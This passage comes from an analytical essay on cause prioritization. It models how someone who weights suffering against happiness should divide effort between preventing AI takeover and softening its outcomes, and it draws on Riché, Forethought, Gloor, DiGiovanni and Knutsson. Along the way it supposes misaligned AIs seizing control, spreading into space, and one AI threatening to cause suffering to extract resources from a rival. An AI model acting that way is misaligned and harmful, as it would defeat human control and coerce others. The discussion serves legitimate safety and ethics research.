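The best split gives softening no effort until *r* reaches 1/3. Its share is 15% when *r* is 1 and 42% when *r* is 10, and it approaches a limit of 50% as *r* grows. The table compares the two examples, again with *G*/*F*₀ = 1,000.

| Exchange rate | *wF*₀/*G* | Softening's share, steady returns | Softening's share, diminishing returns |
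|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 333 | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 55% | 15% |
| 2,460 | 2.46 | 100% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100% | 49% |

In both examples, softening starts to receive funding at the same exchange rate, because when all the money is going to prevention, the first dollar of softening is four times as effective in percentage terms as the last dollar of prevention. In the steady-returns example, softening has this advantage because it is inherently more effective. In the diminishing-returns example, it has the advantage only because the best prevention projects are already funded, so the advantage shrinks as money moves from prevention to softening.

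In the earlier table, *G*/*F*₀ was 50. With those figures, Anna, whose rate was 1, should still give softening nothing, whether returns are steady or diminishing. Ben, whose rate was 100, should give it 90% of the budget if returns are steady but only 25% if they diminish. With the same rate, he chose softening when he could fund only one project.

### Why a view that counts only suffering still funds prevention

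At the 50% limit, someone who cares only about suffering, and so gets no benefit from the happiness that prevention saves, should still spend half of the budget on prevention, because a failure that never happens causes no suffering. This person wants to minimize expected suffering, *p*(*x*) × *F*(*y*), and lowering either factor lowers the product.

Putting all effort into softening would cut the suffering in a failure to 25% of its starting value and leave the probability of failure unchanged. An even split would cut both to 40% of their starting values, which would reduce expected suffering to 16% of its starting value, about a third less than with softening alone.

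This is not true for every set of numbers. In the steady-returns example, if only suffering counts, the best split puts the whole budget into softening, which leaves 14% of the expected suffering. Spending it all on prevention would also reduce suffering, but would leave 61%.

Research on human extinction uses a similar product. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover from a global one. Extinction happens only if all three fail. According to the reference entry *Defense in depth*, if the layers combine multiplicatively, halving the chance that a threat gets past any one layer halves the total risk, whatever that chance was before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that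 splitting the budget among all three layers is usually best.

Their conclusion carries over to AI failure only in part. Softening is a full layer of defense for someone who counts only suffering, because halving *F* halves the whole loss. It is a weaker layer for someone who also values the lost happiness. When *wF* equals *G*, halving the suffering removes only a quarter of the loss from a failure, while halving the probability of failure halves the expected loss. As the exchange rate falls, softening can prevent a smaller share of the loss, so the best split can give it no effort.

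### When dividing the budget is a mistake

Prevention and softening partly reduce each other's value. Successful softening makes each failure less harmful, so there is less to gain by preventing one, and prevention makes it less likely that the softening work will be needed. Diminishing returns can still make it best to split effort between the two, but without them the best plan is to specialize.

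Suppose spending the whole budget on prevention cuts the probability of failure by 40%, spending it all on softening cuts the suffering by 80%, and each effect is proportional to the amount spent. Let *wF*₀ equal *G*, and set the expected loss without any effort to 2. Spending everything on prevention lowers the loss to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Spending everything on softening also lowers it to 1.2, because the suffering part falls from 1 to 0.2. An even split cuts the probability by 20% and the suffering by 40%, so the loss is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, which is worse than spending everything on either one.

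With *G*/*F*₀ = 1,000, this tie occurs at an exchange rate of 1,000. A funder with a rate of 999 should put everything into prevention, and one with a rate of 1,001 should put everything into softening. This sharp switch would make a funder's portfolio look highly sensitive to the exchange rate near the tie, where the choice hardly affects the expected loss.

Chong shows that the way people measure risk can also push them toward an extreme. One common measure, Value-at-Risk, is the loss that will not be exceeded with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Anyone who uses it at that level ignores a loss once its probability falls below a cutoff of 5%. Chong proves that the best plan is then always one of three: doing nothing, using only self-protection until the probability reaches the cutoff, or using only self-insurance. Similarly, a safety standard that only required the probability of AI failure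 to stay below some limit would give developers no credit for making a failure less severe once they had met the limit.

Chong finds that under Tail Value-at-Risk, a measure that averages over the worst cases, the best plan can combine prevention and recovery, and several plans can be equally good. The best plan also depends on costs. Doing more of one kind of work makes the other more expensive if they compete for the same staff, but cheaper if they share setup costs or information. Either effect could arise in AI safety, because researchers who can do this work are scarce, but a better understanding of what an AI is trying to do would presumably help with both preventing failure and limiting its damage.

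### When a softened failure keeps some happiness

So far we have assumed that a failed future contains either suffering or nothing. Softening might also leave something good in that future, in which case softening can be worth funding even for people who give suffering no weight.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* that on many views a future under a misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. It proposes that developers choose the values they try to give an AI partly with failure in mind, so that a system that disempowered humanity would still produce a good future. Forethought also thinks that almost nobody is interested in making such a future somewhat better, and expects this to remain true even if the problem becomes pressing. That suggests the first dollars spent on it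 could do a lot of good, if anyone can find something useful to spend them on.

To add this to the steady-returns example, suppose softening lets a failed future keep a share of *G*. The share starts at zero and rises toward a ceiling *k* as effort increases, in the form *k*(1 − e^(−by)). The cost of a failure is now the happiness that is still lost plus the weighted suffering that remains, and the best share for softening becomes

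y = (1/b) × ln[(b − a)(kG + wF₀)/(a(1 − k)G)]

again held between 0 and 1. With the same numbers as before and a ceiling of 10%, softening starts at an exchange rate of 200 instead of 333. With a ceiling above 25%, it gets some of the budget even when *w* = 0. With a ceiling of 40%, it gets 35% of the budget at *w* = 0.

A person may therefore want to fund softening because they are more hopeful about what can be saved after a failure, even if they don't put a high weight on suffering.

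### Riché's estimates for "Plan B" work

In Maxime Riché's model of this choice, softening is worthwhile because it saves happiness. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché uses the name "Plan B AI Safety" for work on making the future better if alignment fails. Riché's example is giving early AI systems a preference against colonizing space that people could still correct later. If such a system took over anyway, it might stay on Earth and leave the rest of the universe to alien civilizations.

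In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming*, Riché (2025) estimates what this would be worth to a classical utilitarian. The model has three outcomes. A space-faring civilization with aligned AI is worth 1, and one run by a misaligned AI is worth 0. If Earth produces no space-faring civilization, aliens recover 75% of the value that Earth's civilization would have had in expectation. The 75% comes from multiplying two guesses, that aliens would eventually use 84% of the same resources and that they would use them 90% as well.

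In the optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of solving alignment, and in the pessimistic one a 1% chance. Both scenarios assume that an aligned AI always spreads into space and that a misaligned one does so half the time. Riché gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might not, including that destroying humanity takes less capability than also surviving afterward, and that developers may have trained the AI not to value its own survival.

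Riché compares the value of a small improvement in each kind of work under two assumptions about tractability. The first is that equal effort changes any probability by the same number of percentage points. The second is that equal effort changes the log-odds of any probability by the same amount, so a probability near 50% is easier to change than one near 0% or 100%.

| Chance of alignment | Equal effort changes | Value of Plan B | Value of alignment work | Plan B relative to alignment |
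|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | percentage points | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50% | log-odds | 0.12 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 1% | percentage points | 0.015 | 1.00 | 1.5% |
| 1% | log-odds | 0.004 | 0.019 | 19% |

Alignment work here means raising the chance that a space-faring civilization from Earth is aligned, without changing the chance that one exists. It ranks first in every row. If aliens would recover none of the value, Plan B is worth nothing in any row, because it only replaces one empty future with another.

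In the table, pessimism about alignment lowers the relative value of Plan B, the backup plan, because Riché assumes aliens resemble humans. If humanity has only a 1% chance of aligning its AI, the aliens probably fail too, and leaving the universe to them saves very little. The estimate of Plan B's relative value in the pessimistic scenario rises about thirteenfold with the change in the tractability assumption, so the pessimistic row is weak evidence either way.

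The guess about aliens is also very uncertain. Riché's 80% interval for how well they would use resources, relative to humanity, runs from 0.25 to 2. In the optimistic scenario, that interval would put the value of Plan B between 0.14 and 1.12 percentage points. At the top of that range, Plan B would beat alignment work even without any concern for suffering.

We can add an exchange rate to this model by assuming that a civilization run by a misaligned AI is worth −*wF* instead of 0, and that alien civilizations fail in this way as often as Earth's would. In the optimistic scenario, a percentage point of Plan B is then worth 0.5 + 0.75*wF*, and a percentage point of alignment work is worth 1 + *wF*. As the weight on suffering grows, Plan B's relative value rises from one-half toward three-quarters, so a point of Plan B is always worth less than a point of alignment work. A higher rate would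 make Plan B the better choice only if the same money raised Plan B's probability of success by more than it raised alignment's. Likewise, in the steady-returns example, no exchange rate could justify softening unless it was more effective than prevention.

### Which successful future does prevention save?

Most other models of AI priorities have no separate term for the suffering in a failed future. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* models the value of work against AI takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by the default value of a future without takeover. That default value corresponds to *G* alone, where the model above uses *G* + *wF*. For anyone who expects a takeover to cause suffering, leaving out *wF* understates the value of both prevention and softening.

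The *Supplement* multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, which Forethought calls Surviving, by the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, which it calls Flourishing. If Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5% of what is achievable, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth 19 times as much as an extra percentage point of Surviving. Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable, and recommends substantial work on both. These figures don't directly give the share of effort that should go to softening, because most of the work Forethought has in mind would improve futures in which nothing has gone badly wrong.

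One of Forethought's arguments does affect the split between prevention and softening. Prevention makes the most difference in worlds where failure was likely, and those worlds may be badly run in other ways. Forethought imagines two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, the future achieves 19% of its potential and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, the future achieves 1% of its potential and the risk is 38%. The average future achieves 10% of its potential, but a future saved from catastrophe achieves only 1.9% on average, because 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run state.

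*G* in the allocation model should therefore be the happiness in the futures that prevention saves, which may be much less than the happiness in successful futures generally. With Forethought's numbers, *G* falls by a factor of about five. If the suffering in a failure is the same in both states, the exchange rate at which softening first gets money falls from 333 to about 63.

Forethought mentions a consideration that points the other way. If computers can in principle achieve far more with the same resources than they do now, AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also contain more value. That would raise *G* in the worlds where prevention matters most. But the split may not change, because an AI that could do more with the same resources could also cause more suffering. If *F* and *G* rise by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same.

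## Can a high weight on suffering make preventing AI failure undesirable?

In the allocation model above, a successful future contains only happiness, so preventing failure is always an improvement. But a successful future could also contain suffering, and a person who gives that suffering enough weight may think success would be worse than failure.

### When is success better than failure?

Let *S* be the suffering in a successful future. That future is now worth *G* − *wS*, while a failed one is still worth −*wF*. Prevention moves probability from failure to success, so it is good only if success is worth more:

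G − wS > −wF, or equivalently G > w(S − F)

The right side of the second inequality is the weighted suffering that success adds compared with failure. If failure contains at least as much suffering as success, the right side is zero or negative and prevention is good at every exchange rate. If success contains more suffering, prevention is good only below a break-even rate of

w = G/(S − F)

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) describes a useful test case, a future with an astronomically large population in which 99% are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If each good life counts as one unit of happiness and each bad life as one unit of suffering, *G* is 99 and *S* is 1 for every hundred lives. The break-even rate then depends on how much suffering failure would contain.

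| Suffering in the failed future (*F*) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (empty extinction) | 99 |
| 0.5 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 990 |
| 1 or more | none; prevention is good at every rate |

At an exchange rate of 150, the successful future is worth 99 − 150 = −51. That is worse than an empty universe, which is worth 0, but better than a failure with half a unit of suffering, which is worth −75. Someone with this rate can think that even a successful future would be bad on balance and still want to prevent AI failure.

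Althaus's rule is that a person should favor reducing extinction risk when their expected ratio exceeds their normative one. This is the special case in which *F* = 0, where the condition becomes *G*/*S* > *w* and *G*/*S* is the expected ratio. Althaus and Gloor state the same rule in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, which become less attractive the more a person cares about suffering. The rule works for a catastrophe that leaves nothing behind, but it sets the break-even rate too low for an AI failure that leaves a machine civilization. Using it, the person with a rate of 150 would wrongly conclude that prevention does harm.

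Althaus and Gloor also imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by more than a quadrillion to one, so this future involves an s-risk. Yet if every being counts as one unit, the break-even rate is ten billion, even when the alternative is empty extinction. At a rate of 1,000, the suffering would cancel only a ten-millionth of the happiness. At a finite exchange rate, astronomical suffering therefore makes a future worse than extinction only if it is also large relative to the happiness.

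### Funders leave prevention before it becomes harmful

With suffering in the successful future, the expected loss in the allocation model becomes

p(x) × [G − wS + wF(y)]

As the exchange rate approaches the break-even rate, the bracketed term shrinks toward zero, and so does the value of prevention, but softening is still valuable. A funder who can pay for either will therefore move money out of prevention before prevention starts to do harm.

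In the steady-returns example, for the future with 99% good lives and a failure that has half as much suffering, softening gets its first money at an exchange rate of about 40 and the whole budget at about 82. Both rates are well below the break-even rate of 198, so this funder can divide the budget without deciding whether prevention is harmful. The question matters more to someone judging other people's prevention work, or to a researcher whose skills are useful only in prevention.

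Successful softening can also make prevention undesirable. At a rate of 150, prevention is good if failure contains half a unit of suffering. If softening removed all of that suffering, failure would be worth 0 and success would still be worth −51, so someone with this rate should no longer want prevention.

Reducing the suffering in successful futures has the opposite effect. If half of the bad lives in Gloor's example no longer involved suffering, *S* would fall to 0.5, the same as *F*, and prevention would be good at any exchange rate. Gloor points out that almost all value systems would welcome a targeted solution like this, which removes the suffering and keeps the happiness, while only a few would welcome a "solution" that removed both.

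### Which views are downside-focused?

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about very good ones. The classification depends on forecasts as well as values. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because there seems to be more happiness to create in the future than suffering to prevent. The view would become downside-focused if the future looked bad enough.

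Gloor suggests that a view is roughly downside-focused if it considers reducing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating optimized happiness. In a reply to a reader, Gloor puts the cutoff very roughly at 100 and calls the higher figure conservative. Both figures compare extremes of suffering and happiness that advanced technology might produce. Nobody has experienced these extremes, so people may reasonably be unsure what their own exchange rate is.

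In the earlier units, a rate of 100 makes the future with 99% good lives worth −1 per hundred lives, or slightly worse than nothing. Gloor's informal ranking is similar. Upside-focused views place this "flawed paradise" close to the best possible future. Weakly downside-focused views place it near a world that stays as it is today, and strongly downside-focused views place it much closer to a future of astronomical suffering.

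To explain why downside-focused views put preventing s-risks ahead of building utopias, Gloor supposes that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now in 10% of possible futures, and that space colonization produces suffering on a cosmic scale in another 10%. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would remove far less suffering than lowering the probability of the second kind by one percentage point, because one planet is tiny compared with a colonized universe.

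The reader objected that the category lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything. Someone who counts only suffering might want the world to end, while someone with a mild asymmetry might want humanity to settle the stars, and the second person has more in common with a classical utilitarian. Gloor replied that the many possible views recommend roughly two clusters of projects for influencing the long-term future. Gloor may be right about which projects come first, but the sign condition supports the reader's objection. Two people who both put softening first can still disagree about whether prevention is good at all if their exchange rates lie on opposite sides of the break-even rate.

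### Why AI differs from pandemics and nuclear war

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would halt technological progress, so *F* would be close to zero unless another civilization replaced humanity. Misaligned AI would keep developing technology and probably expand into space, since more resources help with almost any goal. The suffering could come from the sources Gloor described in 2016, such as worker programs and detailed simulations. Gloor argues that even a 5% credence that software can suffer would greatly increase the expected harm.

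An aligned AI might use worker programs and simulations too. But if its goals included concern for suffering, it would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid causing it. It might run fewer or coarser simulations, or design its robots to be happy most of the time. This is Gloor's main reason to think that *F* is larger than *S* for AI. If *F* is larger, preventing AI failure is good even in the view of someone who cares only about suffering.

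The analysis is less favorable to preventing other catastrophes. Gloor estimates about an 80–93% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space colonization, because survivors would eventually rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would then make colonization 10–20% more likely, which increases the risk of astronomical suffering. But it would also avoid the risk that a rebuilt civilization would have worse values or fiercer arms races. Gloor tentatively considers the first effect larger and concludes that, on downside-focused views, this work is unpromising and possibly harmful. Gloor admits to knowing less about this subject than about the rest of the analysis.

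Some people argue that preventing extinction is valuable whatever one's view, because wiser descendants could still decide not to colonize space. Gloor replies that most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which careful, compassionate people have lost control and so could not make that decision.

### How near misses change the verdict on alignment

So far, prevention has meant turning failures into successes. Alignment research could also turn ordinary failures into near misses.

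Gloor adds two dangers to those described earlier. First, developers might permanently build in a definition of suffering that leaves out some digital minds, such as insect-like ones, and an AI that shares the human fondness for creating life might then create huge numbers of them. Second, an unaligned AI might threaten to cause suffering unless a well-aligned rival gives up resources, a threat that would be pointless against an AI that didn't care about suffering. Gloor expects most near misses to contain no more suffering than a typical unaligned outcome, but thinks the worst could be exceptionally bad.

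An invented example shows how much this matters. Let success contain 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, as before, and let an ordinary failure contain 2 units of suffering. By the sign condition, turning ordinary failures into successes is good at every exchange rate. Now suppose an alignment project lowers the probability of ordinary failure by 5 percentage points, but only 4 of those points go to success and the other goes to near misses, which contain *N* units of suffering on average. The change in expected suffering, in hundredths of a unit, is

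(4 × 1) + (1 × N) − (5 × 2) = N − 6

If near misses contain fewer than 6 units of suffering on average, the project reduces suffering and everyone should support it. If they contain 20, the project adds 0.14 units of suffering and 3.96 units of happiness, so it does more harm than good at exchange rates above about 28 units of happiness per unit of suffering. This difference barely changes the project's value to a classical utilitarian, who weighs suffering and happiness equally.

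A few terrible near misses can push the average above 6 units of suffering. If nine in ten near misses were no worse than an ordinary failure, the project would increase expected suffering once the tenth contained more than 42 units. Nobody can estimate these figures with confidence, so alignment is a high-variance investment for people who give suffering a high weight.

Overall, Gloor judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. In the example, a careful project that moved all 5 points to success would cut expected suffering by 0.05 units.

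Gloor recommends several ways to take this kind of care. Corrigible AIs, which let people correct or stop them, would leave more time to notice flaws. Developers could first build an AI with limited effects on the world to keep the peace and prevent arms races while people decided what to do next. Early designs should not try to capture human values in full, because partial success produces a near miss. Gloor also considers AI policy that prevents rushed development exceptionally good from all perspectives.

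### Would a surviving humanity make the future better?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more optimistic than Gloor about preventing extinction in general. They first imagine today's people, farmed animals and wild animals spreading into space. Total welfare is positive when they weight each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate the total, but negative when they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight. They conclude that extrapolating from the present is largely inconclusive.

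Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what powerful future agents will want. Those agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things we consider neutral, or value exactly what we consider bad. The paper treats the last possibility as by far the least likely, since an agent could want so many other things. Future agents will therefore probably spend many more resources on deliberately creating good lives than on deliberately creating bad ones. Indifferent agents could still cause suffering as a side effect, for instance in sentient tools, but tools are built to do a job, and a mind designed for happiness would produce much more welfare from the same resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space colonization by humanity's descendants would have negative expected value only on views that focus relatively strongly on preventing bad things.

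They offer further arguments to people who hold such views. If humanity disappeared, extraterrestrials, a new species that evolved on Earth, or an uncontrolled AI might take its place, and any of these might do worse. The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and promote peace and coordination. Like Gloor, they give little weight to the hope that later generations could decide against colonization. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, the option to decide later is worth only 0.07.

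Anthony DiGiovanni disputes much of this. Part of the critique defends views on which no happiness can compensate for extreme suffering, but several objections also apply at high but finite exchange rates. One is that well-meaning descendants might still produce a great deal of suffering. DiGiovanni argues that the values best at spreading will dominate the far future, and that a civilization that wants more life will get more of the suffering that comes with it, even if nobody wants that suffering.

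Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that a more compassionate humanity would improve the lives of wild animals. But DiGiovanni supposes, conservatively, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity spreads or simulates wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. The expected result is one extra Earth's worth of wildlife, whose suffering would cancel the benefit even if humanity relieved all wild-animal suffering on this planet.

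DiGiovanni also gives a test for the argument about rival civilizations. Let *p* be the probability that someone else colonizes space if humanity dies out, and let *x* be how many times as bad their colonization would be as ours. A person who thinks human colonization would be bad should still want humanity to survive if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If *p* is 30%, the figure DiGiovanni attributes to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, their colonization would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as ours. DiGiovanni sees no good evidence that it would be, and notes that later arrivals would have less of the universe left to colonize.

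For someone who counts only suffering, this test is equivalent to the sign condition. The expected suffering after extinction is *F* = *pxS*, which is greater than *S* when *px* is greater than 1. The test is much easier to meet in the case of AI, because an AI that takes over is itself the rival colonizer. If, as Riché assumes, a misaligned AI spreads into space half the time, it would only have to be more than twice as bad as humanity. If it always spread into space, it would only have to be worse than humanity.

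DiGiovanni and Gloor disagree on that comparison. Gloor thinks an AI indifferent to suffering would probably cause more of it than a compassionate one. DiGiovanni finds it plausible, though very tentatively, that unaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans, partly because they might not value sentient life. If failure caused 90% as much suffering as success, for example, the break-even rate in the future with 99% good lives would be 990. Someone could therefore accept DiGiovanni's guess and a rate of several hundred and still want to prevent AI failure, as long as the successful future was that happy.

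DiGiovanni concludes that the case for preventing extinction is weaker than many of its supporters think, so people should put more effort into reducing s-risks and otherwise improving the future. DiGiovanni does not recommend trying to bring about extinction.

### The world destruction objection

If a successful future could be worse than extinction, it may seem that someone ought to end the world. The philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 for his own view, on which no good can make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart used it against negative utilitarianism in 1958, and Ord repeats it in his essay. The objection is that if minimizing suffering were people's only duty, anyone who could painlessly kill everyone would have to do so, and that a theory with this implication can't be right.

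A view with a finite exchange rate has the same implication only if the future is worse than nothing at that rate. In the example with 99% good lives, the rate would have to be above 99. But a future with more suffering than happiness is worse than nothing even at a rate of 1, so the problem can also arise for people who give suffering no extra weight.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, builds on this point to reply that traditional, or classical, utilitarians face a parallel objection. Suppose the beings now on Earth and their descendants would experience 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, for a balance of 90. Someone could kill them all and replace them with beings who would experience 200 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, for a balance of 150. According to traditional utilitarianism, that person should do so, but a negative utilitarian would refuse because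 suffering would rise from 10 to 50.

Knutsson finds the implication of traditional utilitarianism harder to accept. Killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker. Creating more happy beings doesn't seem a good enough reason to kill anyone.

Both sides can answer that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. A negative utilitarian can point out that life might evolve again, that other civilizations might cause more suffering, and that humanity might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals. Knutsson adds that using AI to kill everyone would be especially bad, because the AI might go on to create vastly more beings who can suffer.

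Another common answer is that people get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating consequences. Knutsson thinks this helps neither side, because if having the best consequences still makes an act right, then killing everyone is right whenever it has the best consequences, whatever rules people follow day to day.

The reply is comparative, as Knutsson acknowledges. It removes a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, but someone who thinks that killing everyone would be wrong in both cases can reject both theories. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory, replacing the aim of minimizing suffering with one based on needs so that negative utilitarianism no longer requires the end of all sentient life.

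### Why suffering-focused writers oppose raising extinction risk

Most of the writers discussed here rule out destroying the world without relying on a calculation. Gloor thinks morality includes duties to respect other people's life goals as well as concern for suffering. Hardly anyone's goals are compatible with extinction, so downside-focused altruists should not raise the risk of it and should look for cooperative ways to reduce suffering. Gloor adds that no good would come of people sabotaging each other's work whenever their values or forecasts differed. Even two people with the same exchange rate might end up on opposite sides because one was more optimistic.

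The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends a division of labor in which some people work to ensure that humanity has a future and others work on what could go wrong in it. DiGiovanni gives practical reasons not to try to cause extinction. Violent or disruptive acts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and a failed attempt could leave a damaged civilization that was more likely to produce terrible outcomes. DiGiovanni also cites moral uncertainty, since someone who caused extinction because of a high exchange rate could not undo it if the rate turned out to be wrong.

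Drawing on the ethics of imposing risks, Knutsson (2025) argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent is especially hard to justify when the benefit goes to someone else and doesn't relieve anything bad. Speeding an injured person to the hospital may justify a slightly higher risk to pedestrians, but speeding to give someone a more intense pleasure does not. Knutsson applies this to the far future, where the people who would suffer if things went badly would be different from those who would be happy if things went well. Measures to prevent extinction should therefore generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. The alignment project in the invented example would meet this standard if near misses contained 6 units of suffering or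 fewer on average, but not if they contained 20, no matter how much happiness the project added.

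## What if the exchange rate is not constant?

So far, each person has had one exchange rate for all suffering, mild or severe, and for all happiness, from the first unit to the billionth. Ord's definition of the weak view also allows the rate to change. It might rise as suffering gets worse, or as a future contains more happiness. Some people would also accept ordinary trades between happiness and suffering but see little value in creating happy lives. Any of these views can change how a funder should divide money between prevention and softening.

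### When worse suffering gets a higher rate

Suppose, as in the first example, that a failed future contains 100 units of suffering. The suffering could be spread over 100 lives with 1 unit each, or a single life could contain all 100. At a constant rate, both cases count the same. Now suppose a funder thinks that each unit matters more when the same life contains more of them, and sets the exchange rate equal to the number of units in that life. A life with 10 units then counts as 10 × 10 = 100. The table applies this rule to the two projects that Anna and Ben compared.

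| Where the 100 units are | Weighted suffering | Value of prevention | Value of softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lives with 1 unit each | 100 | 51 | 5 |
| 10 lives with 10 units each | 1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 life with 100 units | 10,000 | 150 | 500 |

The funder agrees with Anna when the suffering is spread across many lives and with Ben when it is all in one life. The recommendation changes at 12.5 units per life, the same number as the old break-even rate.

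A model for this funder needs to account for how suffering is distributed as well as how much there is. If 90 lives contain 1 unit each and one life contains 10, the total is still 100 units, but the weighted total is 190, and more than half of it comes from one life. Using the average of 1.1 units per life would give a weighted total of only 110.

The result also depends on whether softening reduces the number of suffering lives or the suffering in each life. With 10 lives of 10 units each, halving the number of lives halves the weighted suffering, but halving the suffering in each life cuts it by three-quarters. If softening worked entirely by making suffering milder, *b* in the steady-returns example would double from 2 to 4. Softening would then start to receive money when weighted suffering reached one-seventh of *G*, instead of one-third.

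Near misses are more worrying if they cause especially intense suffering. In the invented alignment project, near misses with 4 units of suffering were acceptable at every exchange rate. If that suffering were intense enough to count five times as much, it would count as 20 units. Anyone whose exchange rate for the milder suffering was above about 28 would then judge that the project does more harm than good.

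Several philosophers have argued that pain has extra weight, though not that the weight follows this formula. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that pain is worse for a person than an equally intense pleasure is good, and considers a curve on which each additional unit of suffering is worse than the last. Because this asymmetry concerns what is bad for the sufferer, it avoids Ord's objection that weak negative views can make everyone worse off. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* proposes that pain has extra weight because it is partly self-defeating, in that it drives us to pursue an end while distracting us from pursuing it. If that is the whole explanation, the extra weight might not apply to an artificial mind that pain didn't distract.

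A funder also has to decide whether the rate depends on the suffering in a whole life or in a moment. A life with a thousand mild headaches might get a very high rate on the first approach and a low one on the second. Either way, the rate stays finite as long as it rises gradually. If it became infinite at some level of severity, the funder would hold a lexical threshold view.

### Views that put little value on new happiness

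Another way to give suffering priority is to count happiness for less. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) develops a theory of this kind from Buddhist and Epicurean ideas. According to the theory, an experience free of craving is as good as it can be. Gloor defines craving as a felt need to change something about the experience. Stronger cravings make an experience worse, but more pleasure doesn't make a craving-free experience better. Contentment is therefore as good as ecstasy, and Gloor thinks the theory extends naturally to counting unconsciousness as equally good.

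Gloor asks us to imagine lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning and learning that we could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of our lives. We would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it and would remember none of it afterward. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. We might still go if we had a goal of experiencing pleasure, or if thinking about the offer gave us a craving.

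The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) gives a similar example about other people. A thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would release a harmless gas that would make them euphoric. Pressing it seems nice but not very important, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would clearly be terrible. The center accepts that taking euphoria away from monks who already had it may seem worse to some people than not providing it, but thinks the monks would still be fine without it.

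A more direct objection to tranquilism is that happiness may include a wish for the experience to continue, just as suffering includes a wish for it to stop. Gloor replies that some good states don't seem to include such a wish. For example, people who feel content after taking a sleeping pill rarely try to stay awake to enjoy it. And even if all happiness included this wish, we would still need to decide whether creating a satisfied craving is better than preventing the craving. This makes tranquilism a coherent option, but it doesn't give a hedonist much reason to adopt it.

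Asymmetric person-affecting views also reduce the value of a happy future, but for a different reason. People who hold these views can accept that happiness is good for those who exist, while denying that it is good to create more happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". People who hold these views still think it is bad to create miserable people. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes this asymmetry as a prominent position in population ethics, and notes that a happy life can still be valuable under it through its effects on others.

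### Why the model cannot tell a smaller *G* from a larger *w*

Suppose a person counts the happiness in a successful future at a fraction *d* of its full value. Success is then worth *dG* and failure −*wF*. Dividing both by *d* doesn't change how any two options compare, and it gives *G* and −(*w*/*d*)*F*. Someone who weights suffering normally but counts new happiness at 1% of its value should therefore split the budget the same way as Ben, who counts happiness in full and has a rate of 100.

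It is hard to tell people with a high exchange rate from people who give less weight to the happiness of new beings. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a traveler who can fly either to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or to another planet and make a thousand miserable beings happy. If each miserable being counts as one unit of suffering and each happy one as one unit of happiness, someone who helps the miserable beings could have an exchange rate above 999. They could also have a rate of 1 and value the happiness of new beings at less than 0.2% of the happiness of existing ones.

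The difference does matter when someone has to find a rate for the model. A person with an asymmetric person-affecting view might accept one unit of suffering in their own life for two units of happiness. A researcher who combined that rate with the full value of *G* would recommend too little softening. Suppose people alive today would receive a thousandth of the happiness in a successful future, and this person places no value on the rest. With *G*/*F*₀ = 1,000, a rate of 1 then works like a rate of 1,000, so softening should get 55% of the budget instead of nothing in the steady-returns example.

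The two approaches also differ in value if *d* varies between futures. After an AI takeover, any happy civilization might consist entirely of new beings. On a person-affecting view, softening would add no value by creating such a civilization, but it would still add value by preventing suffering. Prevention would keep some value beyond reducing suffering, because it could save people who already exist.

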